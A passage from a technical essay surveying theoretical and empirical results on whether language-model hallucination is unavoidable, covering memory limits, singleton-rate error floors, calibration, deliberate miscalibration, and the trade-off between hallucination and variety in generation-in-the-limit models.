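Their proof includes a formula for how much data the Rote Memorizer needs. If all but one in 1,000 questions have at most 20 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, the formula requires about 10³⁵ training examples to reduce the hallucination probability to roughly 0.2%. They also show that no other algorithm could do much better in the worst case, where the right answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to any other. Real language has plenty of structure, so they do not suggest that real models need this much data. The proof also requires every answer in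 the training data to be acceptable, which they admit is a strong assumption. Some finite amount of data is enough even if developers know nothing about how long the questions will be, but calculating a sufficient amount in advance requires some knowledge of their length.

Xu accepts this result for what he calls a closed world, where future questions come from the same distribution as the training data. He argues that real systems work in an open world, where tasks are unlimited and the future may not resemble the past. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and keeps expecting to be fed until the day it is slaughtered. He thinks a model can correct false memories of its training data but will inevitably make false generalisations to new cases.

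Xu's argument is a good reason to distrust a low error rate measured on past questions, but it has two weaknesses as support for the premise. First, a generalisation can lack a guarantee of being correct without having a positive chance of being wrong. A system might generalise correctly every time even if nobody could prove in advance that it would. Second, Xu agrees that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by replying "I don't know", but objects that nobody wants a machine that only repeats its records. He argues that a machine that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. This explains why people want systems that generalise, but it does not show that every generator must do so.

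A fixed manual also removes part of the problem. If the manufacturer changes the oil, the interval in the manual may become false, but the manual still supports an answer that repeats it. Only new kinds of question still threaten grounding, because the assistant may misread the page when the wording is unfamiliar.

### The memory theorem

The diagonal argument applies to models of any size. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) instead derives errors from limited memory. Its argument concerns facts with no pattern, such as phone numbers, which a model can reliably reproduce only by memorising them.

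Their setting is a task called membership testing. From a large universe of plausible claims, n are chosen at random to be the facts. Training stores information about those n facts in a limited number of bits. The model is then given any claim from the universe and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is one of the facts. Any claim outside the training data counts as a non-fact, even if it is true, so "non-fact" is much closer to "unsupported" than to "false".

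Programmers have long used data structures called Bloom filters for the same task. A Bloom filter stores a list compactly and never rejects an item on the list, but sometimes accepts one that is not. A counting argument shows why saving memory has this effect. Suppose the model must accept all n facts and also accepts a share q of the non-facts. When facts are a tiny part of the universe, each possible state of its memory accepts about a share q of all claims. The chance that n random facts all fall inside that accepted set is about qⁿ. To have a suitable state ready for nearly any list of facts, the memory needs about (1/q)ⁿ states, which takes

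n × log₂(1/q) bits.

Accepting 1% of non-facts costs 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting one in a million costs 19.9 bits.

Guo and Li's theorem extends this to models that forget some facts and to models that return degrees of confidence. Let P be the distribution of the model's confidence on facts and Q its distribution on non-facts. As facts become a vanishing share of the universe, the minimum memory per fact approaches the smallest value that the allowed errors permit for

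KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Results of this type, which give the least memory needed for a given level of error, are called rate-distortion theorems. If the model may forget half of the facts, accepting one non-fact in a million costs about 9 bits per fact instead of 19.9. But as the share of accepted non-facts goes to zero, the cost grows without limit, unless the model rejects every fact as well.

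They also work out which errors a memory-efficient model makes when it is trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is usual for language models. The best strategy gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most non-facts zero confidence, but a share q of them get the same high confidence as the facts. With b bits of memory per fact, q is 2⁻ᵇ, so a model with 5 bits per fact gives about 3% of non-facts this high confidence. No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also removing all the facts.

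Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The largest had 33,085 parameters. Some strings outside the list received confidences as high as those on it, and in the network with one parameter per string, the divergence between the distributions was within about 12% of the theoretical minimum. When training put more weight on recognising facts, the networks accepted far more non-facts. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers and on 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs). Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

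These experiments support the theorem's account of how memorisation fails, but the networks only scored strings that the researchers gave them. An accepted non-fact becomes an unsupported claim in a chatbot's answer only if a user asks about it or the chatbot produces it unprompted. The share q is an average over the whole universe, most of which no user will mention.

The need for unlimited memory comes from letting the universe grow without limit. For a finite universe, exact storage can take little memory. A list of 10,000 numbers with 13 digits each takes about 31 bits per number, or 39 kilobytes in total, and a program that stores it never accepts a number that is not on the list. According to Guo and Li, large models still make such errors because training gives random facts only a small part of the available memory, as language and reasoning skills reduce the training loss more. In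 the Qwen runs, the facts took up only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the small networks. Guo and Li add that memory no longer limits a system that can consult an external store.

### Generators that never err

The simplest generator that never makes an unsupported claim answers "I don't know" to every input. The program has to produce that reply by rule, because sampling from a full softmax distribution could produce other text. This generator satisfies Guo and Li's theorem by rejecting every fact.

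A generator can also avoid errors by quoting. Kalai and colleagues mention a model that returns text from a random training example and so never errs if the training data contain no errors. Guaranteeing grounding does not require error-free text, because a word-for-word quotation of the manual's misprinted bolt torque is still supported by the manual.

Quotation has a different weakness, because an accurate quote can still imply an unsupported answer. Suppose the manual's chapter on dusty sites includes the sentence "Change the oil every 250 hours." If the assistant returns only that sentence to a technician at a clean site, it implies that the same interval applies there, which the passage does not support. A quoting assistant is safe if it presents its output only as a passage from a stated page. Implying that the passage also answers the question is a further claim that needs support.

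The question database with a calculator, which abstains on everything else, is more useful. Kalai and colleagues describe it to rebut the view that hallucination is inevitable, and cite *Hallucination is Inevitable* as an example of that view. Anyone can check its stored answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, one by one. The calculator can also do calculations that nobody has entered before, and it gets them right because it follows rules that are known to be correct. This also answers Xu's example of 1 × 2. A system can therefore handle new cases correctly if it deduces the answers from rules instead of guessing a pattern from examples.

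In a summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are not inevitable because language models can abstain when uncertain. The database supports the claim that avoiding hallucinations is possible. It can guarantee its answers because it covers an exactly defined set of questions. A language model has to estimate whether it can answer correctly, and if it is ever wrongly confident, it will answer when it should have abstained.

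### Which generators the premise covers

The premise that every generator errs on some inputs is provably true for any model that samples freely from a softmax distribution over all strings, though the proof gives no useful information about how often such a model errs. The premise also holds for a system that must give a definite answer to every question in a subject where no algorithm can answer them all correctly, and for one that must recognise patternless facts from a vast set of possibilities but has too little memory to store them exactly. It is false for programs that only abstain, quote without implying anything further, or return checked answers and correct calculations.

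Most commercial assistants fall between these groups. They write free text, answer questions that no one has checked, and often use truncated or greedy decoding. None of the three arguments settles the matter for these assistants, but observed errors settle it for many of them. Kalai and Vempala's statistical bound, which concerns facts that appear only once in the training data, is another reason to expect errors from models trained to predict text. For the compressor assistant with its fixed manual, the premise remains open until someone finds an unsupported answer or shows that the system cannot produce one.

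## How high is the floor for a model trained on text?

Unlike the three general arguments, Kalai and Vempala's statistical bound gives a useful error rate for a language model, though only for facts that follow no pattern. A pretrained model should make up such facts at a rate roughly equal to the fraction of them that appear just once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain.

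The floor applies to any model that fits its source well enough, whether or not it generates text one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala point out that training a model to predict the next token is statistically the same as training it to predict whole documents, because token probabilities multiply to give a document's probability.

### Counting what a sample has missed

Suppose a training set contains ten statements about people's birthdays. Three give Adams's birthday, two give Baker's and two give Clark's, while Davis, Evans and Ford get one statement each. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone not yet in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Here that is three statements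 out of ten, or 30%.

We can see why this works by removing each statement in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for Adams, Baker and Clark, but not for Davis, Evans and Ford. So in three cases out of ten, the removed statement would have been new to someone who had read the rest. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/N for a sample of N statements.

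A single estimate can be much further off. In the supplement to their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that, with 99% probability, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N)

of the missing mass. For ten statements this margin is more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. For a million statements it is about 0.6 points. The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of facts, provided that the statements are independent draws from it.

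The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. In the small sample, three of the six people appear once, but the singleton rate is 30% because there are ten examples. So "20% of birthday facts appear once" has to mean that facts appearing once make up 20% of the examples.

Kalai and Vempala argue that even a training set covering much of the web contains many facts only once, because public meeting notes and similar posts are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats. They add that in many natural distributions a constant share of items appears once even as the sample grows. They also mention that developers remove duplicates from training data. This makes more facts appear once, but the data are then no longer independent draws, so the singleton rate becomes a less reliable estimate of the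 missing mass.

### The 2024 bound

Kalai and Vempala's original setting has no prompts. The model simply generates statements, each containing one "factoid", a plausible piece of information that is either true or false. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. With probability at least 1 − γ, the rate at which the model generates false factoids satisfies

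hallucination rate ≥ sr − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ) / N),

where

- sr is the singleton rate, which they call the monofact estimate,
- Mis is the model's miscalibration,
- s measures sparsity, meaning that there are at most e⁻ˢ facts for every falsehood, and
- N is the number of training documents.

For 99% confidence, γ is 0.01 and the last two terms become 300e⁻ˢ and about 6.2/√N. If there are a million false lunch statements for every true one, and a million training documents, these terms subtract 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all such posts appear only once. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce false lunch statements at least 49% of the time.

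Calibration in this bound concerns groups of statements, each made up of all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if its total probability for every group equals the source's total. This is a weak requirement. Suppose the training data leave out a thousand true lunch statements, which together make up half of what the source produces, and the model cannot distinguish them from a billion false ones. It spreads half of its probability evenly over all of them. Its total for the group is right, but a statement it picks from the group has only about a one in a million chance of being true.

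The proof is similar. The missing mass is the total probability that the source gives to unseen facts, and the singleton rate estimates it. A calibrated model gives about the same total probability to unseen statements. It cannot separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher floor for calibrated models in general. They construct a model that spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over unseen factoids and the remaining probability evenly over seen ones. Its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate, and with 99% probability its miscalibration is at most about 7.3/√N. They acknowledge that it would be a poor language model, but it shows that the bound is nearly tight.

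### What the 2024 bound assumes

The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, such as what Alexa Wilkins ate, which nobody can work out from what other people ate. A model that has learned how numbers work can infer that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

Falsehoods must also far outnumber facts. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, but that ratio is too low for the 2024 bound to give any floor when the singleton rate is 20%. At 99% confidence, the sparsity term is 300/364, which subtracts 82 percentage points from that rate. The newer theorem for questions and answers reduces this penalty to about half a point.

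The strongest assumption is regularity. After training, every unseen factoid must be equally likely to be true and must have the same expected frequency in the source. Even the lunch example violates this assumption, because someone who ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria on Tuesday did not eat a different lunch elsewhere at the same time. Kalai and Vempala allow for such cases with a factor that multiplies the sparsity term and grows as some unseen factoids become more likely than others. If many people eat the same lunch every day, the factor becomes so large that the bound is useless. Kalai and Vempala accept that a model might learn these habits and hallucinate less.

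Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that regularity combined with sparsity leaves almost no probability for statements that are both new and true, so under the original assumptions no learning algorithm could discover anything. They replace regularity with a "frontier" of unseen claims that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each claim on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on it should produce one discovery for every falsehood. They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using training sets with different singleton rates. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more correct discoveries.

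In subjects with some structure, then, the singleton rate predicts how often a calibrated model will say something new better than it predicts how often the model will say something false. This matters a lot for a guarantee that claims are true, but much less for a guarantee that they are supported. If the data make a conjecture 50% likely and the model states it as fact, the claim is unsupported even if it turns out to be true.

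Regularity has two parts. Without the second, which concerns expected frequencies, the penalty in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows in proportion to the size of the training set, until the bound falls below zero. This left open the possibility that a large enough training set would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, close that gap using only sparsity and the first part of regularity. They measure a model's innovation rate, the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If every unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true, nearly all of a model's new statements are false no matter how much data it has seen, so more data can help only by making the model say new things less often.

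Das and Srivastava also stress that this framework uses "fact" in an unusual sense, to mean any statement that the source has some chance of producing. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The bound is therefore closer to a floor on unsupported claims than the word "hallucination" suggests, where a claim counts as supported if it appears anywhere in the source.

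The remaining assumptions are that the training data contain no errors, that the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and that each document contains at most one fact. Das and Srivastava argue that the conclusions would hold in more realistic settings and might become stronger. Kalai and Vempala are less sure, and their caution seems justified. Errors in the data would probably lead a model to produce more falsehoods, but overlapping facts could lead it to produce fewer. For example, the statement about Alexa's lunch implies that she has eaten at Salumeria, so a model could make that second claim correctly and with good support even if no document contains it.

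Uzunoglu and colleagues report that hallucination rose with the novelty of the training set in simulations by Miao and Kearns, as the bound predicts. But simulations can satisfy the bound's assumptions by design, so they are weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar floor with a different argument. They consider the task of judging whether a text is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. A language model gives every text a probability, so anyone can use it for this task by accepting the texts with high probability and rejecting the rest. If no method could do the task well, the model must also generate errors.

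The theorem uses the following symbols:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of errors. Together they make up all plausible texts, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from. It gives errors a probability of zero.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution, and err = p̂(E) is the probability that the model generates an error.
- T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and B is the set of all other texts. The threshold is the probability that each error would have if the errors shared all of the probability equally.
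- δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)| is the miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces texts in T and how often the source does.
- err_iiv is the judge's error rate on a test in which half the texts come from p and half are errors picked uniformly from E. The judge accepts texts in T and rejects texts in B.

For any model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof takes only a few lines. The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It wrongly accepts the errors in T, each of which has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of appearing in the test. It wrongly rejects the valid texts in B, which appear with a total probability of p(B)/2. Doubling the sum gives

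2 × err_iiv = |T ∩ E|/|E| + p(B),

where T ∩ E is the set of errors in T. Now compare each part with what the model generates.

1. Above the threshold, the model gives each error in T a probability of more than 1/|E|. It therefore generates these errors with a total probability of at least |T ∩ E|/|E|.
2. Below the threshold, the model's total probability for B is at least p(B) − δ. At most |V| of the texts in B are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

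Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

A single birthday shows how the formula works. Suppose the training data never mention Grant's birthday, the only valid answer is the right date, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, which leaves T empty and makes δ zero. The judge rejects everything, so it is wrong about every valid text and right about every error, and err_iiv is ½. The bound is

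2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364,

or 99.7253%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7260%, so the bound is almost exact. If the evidence set is the training data, all 365 dates are unsupported, including the right one.

The bound can also be far below the true error rate. If the model put all its probability on one wrong date, δ would be 1 and the bound would be zero, even though every answer would be wrong.

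With prompts, the theorem has the same form. Each prompt c has its own valid answers V_c and errors E_c, and the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest |V_c| divided by the smallest |E_c|. The 2025 preprint and the 2026 article in *Nature* give the same bounds, but the preprint's Corollary 1, Theorem 1 and Theorem 2 are Theorems 1, 2 and 3 in *Nature*. The article also restores the factor p(r | c), which is missing from the preprint's formula for the training loss with prompts.

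The reduction doesn't produce a number until someone shows that the judging task is hard. In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, slides for a Stanford reading group, Haupt (2025) found the case for a small δ and a small |V|/|E| good, but was less sure how convincing the claim about hard classification is. This concern is fair for most real facts, because names, dates and places often give hints. But Kalai and colleagues can prove that the task is hard for facts with no pattern.

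### Questions with arbitrary answers

In the arbitrary-facts model, prompts arrive according to a distribution μ. Each prompt has a set of possible answers, one of which is chosen at random as correct, independently of every other prompt. The source gives the correct answer with some probability that can vary by prompt and otherwise abstains, which always counts as valid. A prompt is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the N training examples, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by N.

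Whatever algorithm turns the training examples into a model, with probability at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention.

The proof uses an observation from the supplement that the answer to an unseen prompt can be treated as picked at random after training, because the training data contain no information about it. Suppose the judge accepts k of the 365 possible dates for an unseen birthday. It then rejects the right date with probability (365 − k)/365, and on average it accepts a share k/365 of the wrong ones. These add up to 1, so its average error rate on the test is ½ whatever k is, and no training method can lower it for these prompts. The Is-It-Valid theorem doubles this rate to 1, so the whole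 probability of unseen, answerable prompts becomes a floor on errors. That probability is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

The table applies the theorem to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates for each person and δ = 0. The last column gives a limit on the error rate of a calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct.

| Training examples | No model's error rate is below | The constructed model's error rate is at most |
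|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No floor | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

In this setting, the theorem gives no floor when N is below about 330,000. N counts only training examples of the kind in question, so if one applies the theorem to birthdays alone, N is the number of examples about birthdays, not the size of the whole corpus.

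The gap between 8% and 20% at a million examples is slack in the proof, so it does not mean that some method could get the error rate down to 8%. Much of the slack comes from replacing two allowances with a single term that is easier to write but almost three times their total. The allowances are 1.2 percentage points for the difference between the singleton rate and the missing mass, and 2.8 points for luck in how the unseen answers fall. Keeping them separate raises the floor to about 15.5% at a million examples and 19.0% at a hundred million. The slack matters most when singletons are rare. With a singleton rate of 1%, the published bound is still below zero at a hundred million examples, though the missing mass would almost certainly be close to 1%.

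The model in the last column memorises every answer in the training data. For unseen prompts it abstains exactly as often as the source does, and otherwise it picks an answer uniformly at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with probability at least 99% its error rate satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N,

where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. As the training set grows, this limit and the floor close in on nearly the same number, so for arbitrary facts the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve. It is not a prediction of how well real models do, because a model may also forget or confuse facts it has seen.

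The constructed model also shows why adding honest abstentions to the training data doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often the source abstains on each question. Obituary writers who know the date of birth state it, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply a date too, whether or not it has learned the right one. The abstentions in the data reflect what their writers didn't know, so they give little information about which facts the model has failed to learn.

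The theorem assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the prompts in the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. That seems right if questions about obscure people are more common among users than in the training data, but if users ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate could be far below the singleton rate.

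### Why training favours calibration

All of these bounds subtract miscalibration, so they are informative only if miscalibration is small. The reason to expect this is that developers pretrain language models to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p̂(x) over texts x from the source.

Suppose someone takes a trained model, multiplies the probability of every text in T by a number s, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

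L(s) = L(1) − p(T) × ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T)).

At s = 1 the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

The pressure is much weaker for small gaps than for large ones. If the model gives T a probability of 60% when the source gives it 50%, choosing the best s reduces the loss by about 0.02 per text. If the model gives it 51%, the reduction is only 0.0002. Training could easily stop with a gap of one percentage point, which would hardly affect a floor of 20% but would reduce a floor of 1% to zero. The theorem therefore helps explain high error rates but does little to prove that a very low rate is above zero, which the floor argument requires.

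The argument also differs from practice because the loss in the formula is an average over the whole source, whereas developers can minimise it only over the training set. A model trained repeatedly on the same texts can give them too much probability and unseen texts too little. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that repeated training increased calibration error and weakened the link between singletons and discoveries.

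Kalai and colleagues describe a way to measure δ directly. An auditor takes a set of training texts and a set of model-generated texts, and compares how many in each have a probability above the threshold. This is simple when every fact has one fixed form, such as a date in a set format. But ordinary language has many ways to say the same thing, and Kalai and Vempala warn that measuring calibration over meanings may be computationally infeasible.

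The best-known evidence concerns GPT-4. OpenAI's plots show that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Kalai and Vempala note that choosing between given answers differs from generating statements, so the plots support the assumption only indirectly. The plots also show why the floor applies to pretrained models and not necessarily to the assistants built from them. Post-training can take a model below the floor by making it less calibrated. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have had pretraining alone.

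### Facts that repeat or follow rules

Country capitals appear many times in any large training set, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore gives no floor for them, and in practice models rarely get them wrong. Spelling and grammar also have no floor, because they follow patterns that a model can learn. This makes the judging task easy and err_iiv small, even for sentences the model has never seen.

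A model can make errors even where there is no floor. The clearest case is references to books and articles. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so most references appear in several places, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. Yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause, which fits Guo and Li's theorem about memory. Kalai and colleagues also attribute the problem to poor models, and say that a neural network is less reliable than a simple database of titles taken from the same training data.

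Counting letters is another example. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The rule is simple, but the model processes tokens rather than letters, so it represents the problem poorly. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

A poor enough model also has an error floor that does not depend on calibration. Older trigram models, for example, predicted each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities after each. If it outputs "her" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first prompt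 and q on the second. When the two prompts are equally common, its error rate is exactly ½ whatever q is. More training cannot reduce this rate, but a model that uses the whole prompt can avoid the error entirely.

The floor therefore depends heavily on the kind of question. The compressor's bolt torque may appear on the web only in a single manual. There is a clear statistical reason why a calibrated model answering from its training alone would make up figures like this. That reason does not apply to the capital of France, and the theorem does not cover an assistant that is given the manual's page.

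## What must a generator give up to go below that floor?

Kalai and Vempala's floor applies to a model that stays calibrated to its training text. A developer can get below it by training the model to favour facts it has learned well, narrowing the range of things it says, or making it abstain more often. Each of these makes the model's output differ from its training text and makes the model less useful in some way.

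### Deliberate miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest experiments used bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily begin with one film and finish with the director or year of another.

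Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a distribution that gives a few facts very many copies and most facts few. They then drew 10,000 training examples from the copies, trained a bigram model and had it generate 10,000 statements. As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, the bound would require a calibrated model to be wrong nearly every time. The bigram models could do better because their miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate.

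The next experiment kept the training facts fixed and changed only the calibration. A bigram model is built from counts of how often one item follows another. Miao and Kearns picked some of the training examples and added one to the count for every pair of neighbouring items in them. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where the singleton rate was high. Doing it for all 5,000 has no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

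They also fine-tuned (further trained) four small pretrained language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. In the run they describe in most detail, the singleton rate was 27.65%, and they repeated 5% of the examples ten times for the last third of training. The smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its error rate when completing a particular fact, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept falling slowly with ordinary training.

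The results for GPT-2 were much weaker. Late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, and combining early and late repetition had little or no effect. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so the smaller reduction is probably the better guide to how much this method could help them.

These results fit the bound, which allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors but does not require it to. Whether it does depends on the direction of the miscalibration. Miao and Kearns think repetition helps by moving probability towards facts the model assigns high certainty and away from uncertain ones, where it cannot distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. They warn that the model may then mention the repeated facts too often, and compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that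 kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after its developers amplified one of its internal features. They also leave open whether repetition harms a model's ability to learn rules, such as those of arithmetic.

### Saying nothing new

Miscalibration reduced hallucination in these experiments but did not eliminate it. In a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, Das and Srivastava ask whether any uncalibrated model could avoid hallucination altogether. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it says something absent from its training data, and say that a model innovates if this rate is above zero.

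Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of statements missing from the training data. Das and Srivastava keep the assumptions that K is far smaller than U and that every missing statement is equally likely to be true. If a model innovates at all, they prove, the probability that it also hallucinates at some rate above zero is at least

1 − K/U.

The proof applies to any new statement the model might produce. At most K of the U missing statements are true, and each is equally likely to be true, so the new statement is true with probability at most K/U. If it is false, the model hallucinates.

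Das and Srivastava also put a number on the rate. For any γ between K/U and 1, with probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γU)).

If there is at most one true statement for every million missing ones and γ is 0.01, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. A model that says something new 10% of the time therefore says something false at least 9.999% of the time. The formula has no term for miscalibration. A model that spreads its probability thinly over many new statements will mostly produce false ones, because these are far more numerous, and one that puts all its probability on a single new statement will almost certainly have picked a false one.

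Giving up calibration is therefore necessary but not sufficient to prevent all hallucination. A perfectly calibrated model will sometimes say things outside its training data if those data have missed anything, so a model that never hallucinates must be miscalibrated. It must also never say anything outside its training data. The repetition in Miao and Kearns's experiments probably works by making models say fewer new things.

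The theorem fits facts with one fixed form better than it fits ordinary language. If a model rewords a sentence from its training data, the new sentence formally counts as a new statement, but it is much less likely to be false than a random guess. The theorem also describes a model that gets no information about which of its new statements are true. Das and Srivastava suggest that a model could keep producing new statements and hallucinate less if developers checked its outputs and retrained it on the results.

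### Generating correctly without knowing the rule

A different line of theory gives a more optimistic answer about novelty. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a game called language generation in the limit. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes and extends it. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, for example all the valid sentences of some kind. An adversary secretly picks a language K from a collection that the algorithm knows. At each step the adversary reveals another string of K, and it must eventually reveal them all. The algorithm then outputs a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. It succeeds if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to K.

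Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for any countable collection, which means one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Dana Angluin had shown in the 1980s that the related task of working out which language is K is often impossible. One procedure that works is:

1. At step t, take the first t languages on the list and keep those that contain every string revealed so far.
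2. Among the languages that remain, find the last one that lies entirely inside each earlier one.
3. Output an unrevealed string from that language.

Suppose K is seventh on the list. If one of the first six languages lacks a string of K, it drops out when the adversary reveals that string. Eventually, any of the six that remain contain all of K, so the procedure picks either K or a later language inside K. Its output is valid in both cases.

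Such a generator makes a finite number of errors and then never makes another, even though it keeps producing new strings. But no one can tell from the examples when the last error has happened, because the string that would eliminate language 3 may not have appeared yet. A seller therefore could not use this result to promise that a product will make no errors from today on.

The outputs can also be true without being supported. At any step, the strings revealed so far may fit several languages, some of which do not contain the algorithm's output. If those strings are the evidence set, such an output is unsupported even when it is correct.

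### Lost variety

The algorithm can also succeed by producing very little of what it could. Suppose one language in a collection contains every integer, and each of the others contains all integers from some starting point upwards, where the starting point is 0 or any negative integer. An algorithm that always outputs one more than the largest number revealed so far never makes an error, but it never produces a number below those revealed.

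Now suppose the algorithm must also have full variety. From some step onwards, the numbers it might produce, together with those already revealed, must be exactly K. The adversary can defeat any such algorithm:

1. It reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the algorithm's range is exactly the numbers from 0 upwards. This must happen eventually, because K could be that language.
2. It reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm's range is exactly the numbers from −1 upwards.
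3. It reveals −2 and carries on in the same way forever.

The adversary eventually reveals every whole number, so K contains them all. But the algorithm's range keeps falling short of K and never settles on it. For this collection, no algorithm can both stop making errors and cover everything valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study this trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation* as one between hallucination and mode collapse, which is a generator's tendency to produce only a narrow part of what it should.

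How much variety a generator must give up depends on how one measures variety. Kleinberg and Wei measure the share of K that the algorithm ever outputs, which they call its density. For any countable collection, they found an algorithm that covers at least half of K in the long run while making only finitely many errors. Half is the best any algorithm can guarantee, because strings the adversary reveals first don't count toward the algorithm's share.

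Panigrahi and colleagues allow the algorithm to keep making errors forever but limit their long-run share to β. Even a limit of zero permits infinitely many errors. For example, an algorithm that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps and a million in its first trillion, so the share falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% and continues toward zero. For some collections, an algorithm can keep errors this rare but cannot limit them to a finite number.

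The paper's main result is a hierarchy. For every β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which the lowest achievable error rate is β. For one extreme collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. The paper also shows that for any density α up to one half and any β above 0, there is a collection for which the lowest achievable error rate is β and the greatest achievable variety is α. For these collections, accepting more errors does not allow the algorithm to cover more of K.

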